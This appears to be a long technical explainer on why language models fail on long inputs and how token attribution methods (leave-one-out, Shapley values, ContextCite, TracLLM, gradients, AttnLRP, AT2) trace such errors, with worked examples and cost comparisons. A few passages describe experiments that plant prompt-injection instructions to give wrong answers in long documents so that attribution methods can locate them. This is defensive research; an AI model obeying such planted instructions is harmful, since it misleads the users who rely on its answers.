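# Finding the causes of long-context failures in language models with token attribution, attention maps and causal interventions

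## What has to be explained when a model fails on a long input?

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Its context is the text it can take in at once, and the largest contexts have grown from a few thousand tokens to about a million, roughly the length of several long novels. People now fill that space with contracts, codebases and medical files. Models sometimes miss a clearly stated clause, confuse it with a similar one, or fail at a calculation that they get right when given it alone.

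A long-context failure is an error that a model makes on a long input but not when it gets only the relevant part. If the model also fails on the relevant part alone, it has some other problem. The evidence is the span of the input that contains the information needed for the answer. The text around it is filler, and filler similar enough to be mistaken for the evidence is a distractor.

*Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models by the database company Chroma, gave a popular name to the observation that output gets less reliable as the input grows, even on simple tasks. The name doesn't identify a cause, and several quite different faults inside a model would produce the same decline.

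### One token's way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hides the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and ends the input with "The secret code of the river is". The model should continue with 4821, and whether it does depends on what it computes at the last token, "is".

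The model first turns that token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each of which reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

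A layer has a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, and a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. So only attention heads can move 4821 from its position in the input to the end.

1. It multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query.
2. It multiplies the vector at every position it can read by two other matrices, which gives each of those positions a key and a value.
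3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the numbers pairwise, add them up, scale by a constant). This is the position's score, s.
4. The softmax function turns the scores of all n positions into attention weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

5. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and sends the sum through a fourth matrix, the output projection, into the residual stream.

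For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to 1, so one position's weight can rise only if others fall. No weight is ever exactly zero, so even irrelevant tokens get a little weight.

Elhage and colleagues point out that where an attention head reads is separable from what it writes. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which sets the attention weights. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what a position contributes when the head reads it. A head can therefore put nearly all its weight on the right sentence and still pass on nothing useful.

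The causal mask also limits each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens. When the model processes the number 4821 in the middle of the text, it has no access to the question that comes later, so it can't use the question to mark the number as the one the user will want. In a simplified picture, retrieving the number takes two steps, and either can fail. First, a head in an early layer copies "river" from a few tokens earlier into the residual stream at 4821. Then a head in a later layer, operating at the final "is", matches its query to the key at 4821 and copies the number to the final position.

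The attention scores described so far don't depend on word order. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) adds this dependence by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key through an angle that grows with the token's position, faster for some pairs than for others. Because queries and keys rotate by the same rule, the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them as well as on their content.

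### What the failures look like, and how researchers measure them

Suppose a 300-page contract sets out its notice period on page 150. A model that correctly quotes the clauses on pages 2 and 299 may still answer that the contract has no notice period. The standard way to measure this kind of failure is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long text, asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this at many depths and text lengths. The tester can control the needle's position exactly, but the test is easy because, as *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues, the needle is unrelated to the surrounding text and so stands out.

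The position of relevant text in the input still affects accuracy in newer models. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on simple questions whose supporting sentence appeared at different depths in inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was lowest when the sentence was near the middle.

Another weakness of needle tests is that the question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can succeed by matching strings. NoLiMa ("no literal matching"), a 2025 benchmark, removes the shared wording. In an example that *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) quotes, the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model can connect the two only by knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

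Small open models do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) measured Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of input and 17.2% with 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's at 30.6% and 4.0%. On a conventional question-answering task over the same range, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. A model that gets 37% right on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens may fail to connect the opera house with Dresden in many of the other cases at any length, so only the further drop at 32,000 tokens is clearly due to long input.

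Distractors produce a different error. If the text also contains a superseded note that gives the river's code as 7130, a model that answers 7130 has retrieved the wrong information. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the NoLiMa evidence in every input and varied the surrounding text. Passages that a retrieval system had picked as relevant to the question lowered the score more than the same number of random passages.

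MRCR, a benchmark that OpenAI uses, tests for such confusions. It hides several near-identical items in a long synthetic conversation and asks for a particular one; LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* page gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". Scores on the version with eight similar items have risen quickly. In March 2026 *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey on a personal website, reported 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in the same range.

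A model can also have all the information it needs and still reason worse on a long input. For example, it can answer an exam question correctly but get the same question wrong when thousands of tokens of unrelated text separate the question from the answer options. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes such failures to context length itself, though Liu disputes part of this claim.

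With realistic documents the pattern depends heavily on the task. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, gave four models 6,550 questions over documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Scores fell sharply with length when the evidence lay scattered through the document and stayed fairly stable when it sat in one area. Doubling the number of dependent reasoning steps went with about as large a drop as doubling the length. (These are associations. Qin and colleagues did not vary the properties experimentally.)

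GraphWalks, which fills the input with the links of a network, shows something similar in a stronger model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, at 256,000 tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.96 when listing the nodes that point to a given node and 91.1 when searching outward step by step. Agentpedia's account of the same results gives scores of 97.5 and 79.4 at a million tokens. With the longer input, the score fell by about 2.5 points on the lookup and nearly 12 on the stepwise search.

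The gap is wider still in *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 models on tasks such as following balls under cups through a long series of swaps. At 512,000 tokens, leading commercial models from mid-2026 had nearly perfect recall, but on several of these tracking tasks they often did no better than naive guessing strategies. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tasks by writing code. These tasks fit the definition of a long-context failure only loosely, because every swap is relevant. A longer input therefore means more work, and it can't be shortened to only the relevant part.

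The same problem affects many benchmarks that are closer to real work. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which asks for syntheses of long medical records, the best model in November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2) passed 43.9% of the time. Without a score for the same questions on short extracts, nobody can tell how many of the errors come from length. The long-context part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 consists of a single coding benchmark, where long-context ability is even harder to separate from programming skill.

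### The suspected causes

The most obvious possible cause is attention dilution. Softmax gives every added token some attention weight, so the share left for the evidence can fall even though the evidence has not changed.

RoPE is another, because it makes scores depend on distance. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) give the example of a head whose query comes from the word "country". At one distance "France" correctly scores higher than "chair", but at another "chair" scores higher. They also describe the opposite fault, where the score changes so little between positions that the head cannot distinguish neighbouring tokens.

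The causal mask lets early tokens influence more positions than late ones. In an input of 10,000 tokens, the tenth token can influence 9,990 later positions, and the tenth from the end can influence nine. The mask also carries information about order. Wu and colleagues note that models with a causal mask can learn position without any explicit encoding, so a model still has information about position after RoPE is removed.

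Many heads put a large part of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. A common explanation is that softmax forces a head to put its weight somewhere, and the first token is a harmless place for it when nothing in the text matches. Sinks are useful if this is right, but they could also be drawing weight away from evidence needed for the answer, and an attention map looks much the same in both cases. When Liu hides filler from a model, he keeps the first few tokens visible so that the experiment does not disturb the sink.

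Head size is a less discussed factor. According to Elhage and colleagues, an attention head often works with only 64 or 128 numbers. It has to use these to pick out one key among perhaps hundreds of thousands, and as the number of keys grows, more of them will resemble the right one by chance.

All five of these are features of the architecture or direct consequences of it. The rival explanation is training. Ordinary text seldom requires a reader to connect two sentences 100,000 tokens apart, so a model may have had little practice at it. There is some direct evidence that training matters. In tests by Yen and colleagues, models with additional training for reasoning and instruction-following often did worse than the base models they came from. The two versions share an architecture, so it cannot account for the difference. Part of the difference arose because the reasoning models often ran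 out of their output allowance before they had made much progress.

### Why scores cannot decide between them

Adding filler to an input changes several things at once. Softmax divides the attention weight among more positions. The evidence is usually farther from the question, which changes the RoPE rotations. The evidence also shifts relative to the start of the text, where the causal mask and the attention sink have their effects, and the input may exceed the lengths that were common in training. A curve of accuracy against length doesn't separate these effects. A dip in accuracy for evidence in the middle of the text doesn't identify the cause either, since it could come from the causal mask's bias toward the beginning and RoPE's bias toward the end, or from training documents that put their important content in those places.

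Some errors have none of the suspected causes. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had Qwen3-32B count records in inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. At the full length, with a single record to find, the model was right in 22 of 30 attempts when it answered directly and in 14 of 30 when it reasoned first. Of the 16 errors after reasoning, 12 were outputs that stopped at a limit of 4,096 tokens, and most of those 12 had got stuck repeating phrases, so the lower score does not by itself show that reasoning goes wrong over long inputs.

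Better behavioural tests narrow down the possible causes of a failure. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) has models cite the needle as well as answer the question, which helps to distinguish failing to find the evidence from finding it and misusing it, but doesn't explain why a model failed to find it.

Outsiders have to guess at even parts of a closed model's architecture. Epoch AI, a research institute, timed how long GPT and Claude models take to begin answering as the input grows, and inferred from the difference that the two companies' models process long inputs in very different ways. The rise from 73.8% to 96.3% between two OpenAI models shows that the failure can be fixed, but outsiders cannot tell what fixed it.

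### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Why did the model answer 7130?" can mean at least four things.

| Question | A possible answer in the river example | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which token? | The superseded note drove the answer | Remove the note, and the model answers 4821 |
| Which component? | One head in a middle layer carried 7130 to the last position | Change that head's output and nothing else, and the answer changes |
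| Which mechanism? | RoPE gave the note a higher score than the evidence at those distances | Keep the content and change only the rotations, and the preference reverses |
| Architecture or training? | Models with RoPE do this whatever their training data | Train models that differ in only one of the two |

An answer to one of these questions does not answer the next. A map in which a head gives the evidence little weight does not show that softmax is unsuited to long inputs. That conclusion goes from a component to a mechanism to a verdict on the architecture, but the map is evidence only about the component, and weak evidence, since the head may have had no influence on the answer. In Liu's experiments, the attention left on the evidence predicts errors much better than length does. Liu never changed that attention to see what would happen, and is careful to call the result predictive rather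 than causal.

Similarly, a mathematical proof that a design has a weakness does not show that the weakness caused a particular wrong answer. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a RoPE score cannot keep both its preference between two tokens and its sensitivity to position beyond some length. But a model has many heads, and training may have taught other heads to compensate. For the same reason, a failure that disappears after more training could still have been caused by the architecture.

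An outsider studying a closed model can investigate only one of the four questions, the one about tokens, by deleting text and running the model again. The other three require access to the weights, and the last may also require training new models.

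## How can an error be traced to particular input tokens?

Token attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. The most direct way to get such a score is to delete a part and run the model again, as in the river example, where removing the superseded note changes the answer from 7130 to 4821. (Researchers apply the same logic to components inside the model, where they call it ablation.)

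A researcher first has to choose which output to explain. Most methods hold the model's answer fixed and measure how probable it remains when the input changes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead explains the logit difference between a wrong token and the correct one. The researcher also has to decide whether to divide the input into tokens, sentences or passages.

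*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a model to write a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement, as a citation does. Tracing an error requires contributive attribution, because the input may contain no text that supports the error. For example, when a model misreads a clause in a contract, that clause caused the model's statement even if nothing in the contract supports it.

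### Removing text

Leave-one-out deletes each part in turn. With f as the probability of the original answer, the score of part i is:

LOOᵢ = f(all parts) − f(all parts except i)

Deleting one sentence at a time works when a single sentence is responsible for the answer, but it fails when the text repeats information, as long documents often do. Suppose two sentences each state a contract's notice period, and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.95 with either or both of them and 0.05 with neither. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.95, so both score 0, the same as an irrelevant sentence, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

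Another method is to give the model each sentence alone instead and measure how probable the answer becomes. This works when several sentences contain the same information, but it fails when the answer depends on a combination of sentences. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", which show that Alice is taller than Charlie only when read together.

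Shapley values, which come from game theory, cover both cases. Imagine adding the sentences to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and recording how much each one raises f when it arrives. A sentence's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts and S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. In the contract example, whichever of the two sentences is added first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95, a gain of 0.90, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.45. The values add up to 0.90, the difference in probability between the full context and no context. Shapley values always add up to this difference, and *Do VLMs Answer Without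 Looking?* (2026) lists this among the properties that define them.

The table compares the duplicate case with a case where the model needs both sentences, and the probability is 0.95 when both are present and 0.05 otherwise.

| Score of each sentence | Either is enough | Both are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.90 |
| Sentence alone, compared with no context | 0.90 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 |

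Shapley values find the right sentences whether those sentences duplicate or complete each other, but the values are identical in the two cases. Leave-one-out scores differ, so it makes sense to run leave-one-out on the few sentences that a Shapley method has picked out.

The number of runs is a bigger problem. An exact calculation needs one run for every possible subset of the sentences, which is more than a million runs for 20 sentences. The usual shortcut is to sample a few random orders of the sentences, which takes n runs per order for n sentences.

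Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, compute exact values using a simpler stand-in for the language model. For each context token, they store a vector representing the words just before it. To explain the token 7130 in an answer, they find the stored tokens whose preceding words most resemble those before 7130, and let these neighbours vote on what comes next. A context token scores highly if adding it often swings the vote to 7130. The time needed to count those cases grows with the square of the number of tokens, instead of exponentially. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11–23% over earlier methods on two benchmarks of token-level attribution. But the scores measure a token's influence on the vote, not on the language model. A high score shows that the context contains a matching token in a similar setting, but the language model may still have got the number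 some other way.

### Fitting a line to random deletions

ContextCite also needs far fewer runs, and it keeps the real model:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal chances.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability p of the original answer. Convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear fit better.
3. Repeat this at least a few dozen times.
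4. Fit a linear formula, b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, to the results, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed in and 0 if it did not. The fitting procedure (LASSO) penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero.

The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use only 32 runs to explain an answer about a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 results. The penalty makes this possible because, in their data, usually only a handful of sentences affect a given statement.

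A linear formula has no way to express "either is enough". If one skips the conversion and the penalty and fits the contract example directly, each sentence gets a weight of 0.45, the same as its Shapley value. But the formula then predicts a probability of about 1.18 with both sentences and 0.28 with neither, where the true values are 0.95 and 0.05. So it picks out the right sentences and gets the size of their effects wrong. (The agreement with Shapley is exact here because only two sentences matter. A related method, KernelSHAP, gets Shapley values for any number of parts from a linear fit that gives most weight to very small and very large subsets.)

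### Searching a long input

TracLLM finds the few passages that matter most without scoring every passage. To find five:

1. Split the text into eight groups of passages.
2. Score each group, for example by its Shapley value with whole groups as the parts.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the others.
4. Halve each remaining group and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

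The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of passages. Wang and colleagues refine the scoring by averaging only the largest gains, for instance the top 20%, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning produces a large gain only in orders where the rest of the chain is already present. They also combine several scoring methods by taking the highest score. They prove that the search with Shapley values finds every responsible passage when any one of them is enough or when all are needed, provided that it keeps at least as many groups as there are responsible passages.

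Their experiments are among the few on fairly long inputs. In one, they inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in documents averaging about 11,000 words. They then divided each document into 100-word passages and tested how well each method found the passages with the planted text. In another, they placed false texts among 50 retrieved passages. The model was Llama-3.1-8B. Precision is the share of the returned passages that contained planted text.

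| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Seconds | False texts: precision | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Model cites its own sources | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley, sampled | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
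| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out does badly for the same reason as in the contract example, because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others. Testing each passage alone takes about a hundredth of the time TracLLM does and matches it on the planted instructions, partly because each planted text could produce the wrong answer by itself. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about errors that need two distant passages, where TracLLM's search should have its advantage.

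### Gradients

Gradient methods avoid repeated runs. After one ordinary forward run, a backward pass computes how fast the output would change with each number in the input. The simplest score multiplies each number in a token's vector x by its gradient and adds up the products:

scoreᵢ = Σ_d xᵢ,d × ∂f/∂xᵢ,d

Gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking the token's vector to zero, assuming that the output keeps changing at its present rate, which it often doesn't. For example, suppose the output probability is 0.05 + 0.90 × min(1, a + b), where a and b measure, from 0 to 1, how fully each of the two contract sentences is present. When both are fully present, a small reduction in either changes nothing, so both gradients and both scores are zero.

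Integrated gradients address this by starting from an empty baseline x′ and averaging the gradient along the straight path to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The probability climbs until both reach 0.5, then stays flat. The gradient for each sentence is therefore 0.90 over half of the path and 0 over the other half, which gives each sentence 0.45, the same as its Shapley value. In practice, one sums the gradients over a limited number of steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses 20 steps, with the vector of an end-of-sequence token as the baseline. The method works well in the toy example but not reliably in real transformers, and most points on the path are blends of a word and a blank, which never occur in normal use.

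### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A gradient measures sensitivity, meaning what a slight change in the input would do. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with methods that split up the logit itself. The main one is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the logit of the chosen token, treats it as a quantity of relevance, and passes it back through the network layer by layer until it reaches the input. In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed:

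Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the output of unit j, xᵢwⱼᵢ is what input i added to it, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a unit, giving an output of 4, the first input gets three quarters of the unit's relevance.

Attention is harder, because it multiplies two things that both depend on the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive rules for it. A head's output is a sum of products of attention weights and values. AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally, so that half goes to the attention weight (where the head read) and half to the value (what it read there). The half that goes to the weights then passes back through the softmax. If sᵢ is a position's score, aᵢ its attention weight and Rᵢ the relevance that has arrived at that weight, the score receives:

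sᵢ × (Rᵢ − aᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

The query and key each receive half of this relevance, and the process continues into the layers below. Normalisation steps and simple nonlinear functions pass relevance on unchanged. The softmax would give each of n positions a weight of 1/n even if every score were zero. Because this default weight doesn't depend on the input, AttnLRP leaves part of the relevance at the softmax unassigned.

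The procedure can be implemented by multiplying the input by a modified gradient, which takes about as much compute as one backward pass. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and propagates all relevance through the values. This is simpler, but it ignores what caused the head to attend to particular tokens, which is often what needs explaining when a model has picked up 7130 instead of 4821.

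Dividing relevance equally at each multiplication can make the explanation depend on the order of the multiplications, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the program computes 2 × 3 first, halving the relevance at each step gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 × 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The paper also compares two small attention networks that compute the same function in different orders. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, while leave-one-out gave both networks identical scores, as did integrated gradients.

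According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing LRP methods for transformers also ignore the position encoding and lose the relevance that belongs to it. This matters for long inputs: if a head attended more to the note than to the evidence because of their distances from the question, these methods could not show that distance was the reason.

### Learning which heads to trust

The model already computes attention weights, so collecting them takes almost no extra computation. A simple attribution method is to average them over all heads. In the ContextCite experiments, this method performed almost as well as the fitted linear model for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Averaging gives equal influence to heads with different functions, such as one that locates the relevant number and one that attends to punctuation.

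Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replace the average with a weighted sum. Their method, AT2, scores part i as:

scoreᵢ = Σ_h θ_h × Attn_h(i)

Attn_h(i) is the attention that head h gives to the tokens of part i, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ_h is a coefficient for that head. The coefficients are learned from 2,000 examples. Each example is run 32 times with a random half of its tokens hidden each time, and θ is adjusted until the scores predict how the probability of the answer changes. This takes about 64,000 forward passes but is done only once per model. Explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass.

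In the paper that introduced it, AT2 performs about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each example using many deletions, and clearly better than average attention or gradients. Coefficients learned from general instructions work nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. *AttnTrace* (2025), another attention-based method for long contexts, reports better results than earlier approaches.

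AT2 can mislead when used to explain failures, because its coefficients describe what each head usually contributes. If a head attends to the evidence but passes on nothing useful in a particular case, AT2 still gives the evidence a high score.

### Cost at 100,000 tokens

A text of 100,000 tokens has about 4,000 sentences of 25 tokens, or 750 passages of 100 words. The number of model runs needed to trace an error depends on the method and, for most deletion methods, on the size of the unit deleted.

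| Method | Passes through the model |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient times input, AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 20 forward, 20 backward |
| Leave-one-out | 100,000 forward for tokens, 4,000 for sentences, 750 for passages |
| Shapley, five random orders | 500,000 forward for tokens, 20,000 for sentences, 3,750 for passages |
| ContextCite | 32 to 500 forward in published tests, all on shorter inputs |
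| TracLLM, five passages, five random orders | Under 400 forward for passages, most on much shorter text |
| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass, after training |

If a forward pass takes ten seconds, leave-one-out needs about two hours for passages, 11 hours for sentences and 11 or 12 days for tokens. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) mentions smaller proxy models, coarse-to-fine searches and the reuse of stored keys and values as ways to reduce this time. When a sentence is deleted, the keys and values for the text before it can be reused because the causal mask prevents later text from affecting them, so the model only has to reprocess the text after the deletion.

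Even a single backward pass takes considerable memory or computation, because the computer must store or recompute intermediate results from the forward pass. More elaborate gradient methods become slow at much shorter input lengths. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses second derivatives, reports 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples at only 2,048 tokens. Splitting the text into overlapping windows cuts this to 690 seconds with a modest loss of faithfulness, but a small window can't contain both the question and the evidence when they are 50,000 tokens apart.

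The choice of unit affects the scores as well as the amount of computation. Token scores can single out one number in a sentence that contains several facts, but a sentence with a single word missing may make little sense. Passage scores take less computation and are easy to read, but one passage may contain both the evidence and a distractor, whose effects then partly cancel. The unit can also determine whether duplicates distort the scores. Leave-one-out gives a passage the full 0.90 if it contains both statements of the notice period, but if the statements are in different passages, each passage gets 0.

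### Influence that passes through the model's own text

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. Suppose a model is given a prompt with the number of pens in two boxes, 12 and 30, and has to find half of the total. It writes "Together they hold 42 pens" and then "Half of that is 21". The first sentence came from the two facts in the prompt, and the second came almost entirely from the first.

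Researchers usually explain the answer by scoring each earlier sentence for its direct influence on "Half of that is 21" and keeping only the scores for the prompt. Suppose the intermediate sentence has 0.9 of the direct influence and the question has 0.1. Discarding the intermediate sentence's score gives the question all of the credit and the two facts none. Deleting a fact from the prompt also understates its influence if the model's written reasoning is left in place, because the reasoning still contains the number 42 and the answer hardly changes.

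Walker and Ewetz correct this with an attribution graph. They score the influence of all earlier text on each generated sentence, set negative scores to zero, and rescale the rest so that the influences on each sentence sum to 1. These numbers form a matrix A, with one row for each sentence. Influence along a path is the product of the numbers on its links, and the total over all paths, direct and indirect, is:

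Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. If each fact had half of the influence on the intermediate sentence, each now gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the answer, and the question keeps its 0.1.

They tested this on short problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and measured how many of the necessary sentences received roughly their fair share of the credit. The graph improved this coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, but the best result was still only 0.635 out of 1. A graph built from poor direct scores is still poor, and with integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B, coverage fell from 0.160 to 0.151.

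The rescaling also sets negative scores to zero, which removes any record of text that made the answer less likely. Because the influences must sum to 1, they attribute the whole answer to the prompt even when the model answered from what it learned in training. ContextCite can give every sentence a score near zero in that case.

*Tokengeist* (2026) extends the same idea to conversations with AI agents. It traces influence recursively through earlier turns and can use any of several attribution methods for each step. This is probably the more realistic setting for a long agent session, since a wrong figure may enter in one tool result, reappear in a summary, and reach the answer only through that summary.

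### Testing an attribution by deletion

With real documents nobody knows the true contributions, so researchers test whether the scores predict what happens when text disappears. A common measure is the top-k drop:

log p(answer | full input) − log p(answer | input without the k highest-scoring parts)

A larger drop means the method has found parts that matter more. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is a broader test. It deletes many random sets of parts, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the remaining parts, and computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. Other tests delete parts one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and plot how the probability of the answer falls.

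Achtibat and colleagues measure the area between two such curves, one that starts with the most relevant tokens and one that starts with the least relevant. For LLaMA 2-7B predicting the next word in Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85 and integrated gradients 4.05. Gradient times input scored 0.18, barely above the −0.07 for a random order. Walker and Ewetz found that their graph beat direct attribution in every deletion test they ran, by 11% on average on two datasets and 16% on the third. In prompt-injection attacks, where an attacker hides instructions in the text, ContextCite gave the planted sentence the highest score more than 95% of the time.

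However, different tests can favour different methods. You et al. compared attributions for BERT, a small older model, on short film-review sentences. CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.22. When they deleted words cumulatively, AttnLRP scored slightly higher, at 0.83 against 0.79. On longer reviews, leave-one-out scored only 3.14 in the cumulative test, while both LRP methods scored above 6. This is probably the duplicate problem again, since a long review expresses the same opinion many times, and it would make agreement with leave-one-out a poor standard for such texts.

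Deletion tests also favour some methods. ContextCite and AT2 fit their scores to the results of random deletions, and LDS measures how well scores predict such results. Neither gradients nor AttnLRP has that advantage.

The most common objection is that removing pieces of an input makes it unusual. A model has seen few contracts with every second sentence missing, so the probability of the answer may fall because the text is strange, not because the model lost something it used. Walker and Ewetz fill the gaps with end-of-sequence tokens in their tests, but this is hardly more natural. ReAGent, one of the methods they compare, uses another language model to write plausible replacements, but these can add new information. Using the area between two curves helps somewhat, since strangeness lowers both curves. Both Achtibat et al. and You et al. acknowledge the problem, but neither solves it.

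Deleting text to trace a long-context failure also shortens the input, which can make the failure disappear. ContextCite removes about half of the sentences in every run, so for an error at 100,000 tokens it measures how the model behaves at about 50,000, where the error may not occur. By its last round, TracLLM runs the model on ten passages at most, or about a thousand words. By definition, a long-context failure goes away when the model gets only the relevant part, so the shorter inputs that reduce computation can also remove the error these methods are meant to explain. Leave-one-out barely changes the length, but it takes many model runs and misses information that appears more than once. Hiding tokens with an attention mask, as AT2 does in training, can keep the remaining tokens at their original positions, though fewer tokens then compete for attention. A better control is to replace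 each deleted sentence with neutral text of the same length. ContextCite mentions placeholders as an option but uses plain deletion.

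## What does token attribution reveal about real failures, and what does it miss?

Researchers usually test attribution methods on errors they planted themselves. Tan and colleagues instead studied errors that small Qwen3 models made on ordinary benchmarks, including GAIA2, which tests AI agents on inputs averaging about 12,400 tokens. They wanted to know whether attribution scores help people find out why a model went wrong.

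### A wrong token and its alternative

Much of what makes a comma likely at some point in a sentence also makes "and" likely, for instance that a phrase has just ended. To find out why a model wrote the comma, it therefore helps to explain the difference between the two:

Δℓ = logit(wrong token) − logit(contrast token)

The contrast token is one that would have corrected the output. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out in Δℓ. Tan and colleagues trace Δℓ back to the input with AttnLRP, the relevance method described earlier. A positive score means an input token pushed the model towards the error, and a negative score means it pushed the model towards the contrast token.

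In one case, the prompt asked for a Japan itinerary in a Shakespearean style, without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The contrast token was "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have a clearly negative score, since it is the reason not to write a comma. It does in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B, so Tan and colleagues class the error as underweighting of a relevant token. A plain gradient gave its strongest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which would have misled someone debugging the error.

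"Underweighting" may be slightly inaccurate, though, because AttnLRP gave "not allowed" and "commas" more importance than the gradient did on the same prompt. The small model may have responded to the instruction without becoming less likely to produce a comma. That fault would need a different fix than losing the instruction would.

### Which failures can be studied this way

Finding the two tokens takes several steps:

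1. Four language models separately pick the first token at which the output left the correct course.
2. If at least two agree, human annotators check the choice.
3. The researchers look through the failing model's ten likeliest tokens at that position for one that leads to a correct result when substituted. If there is none, they try a larger model's top ten, and then propose a token by hand.
4. They keep the pair only if Δℓ is above 1, which means that the wrong token was at least 2.7 times as probable as the alternative.

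On the three benchmarks with short inputs, at least two of the four models agreed on the exact token in 56–74% of cases, and to within three tokens in 87–89%.
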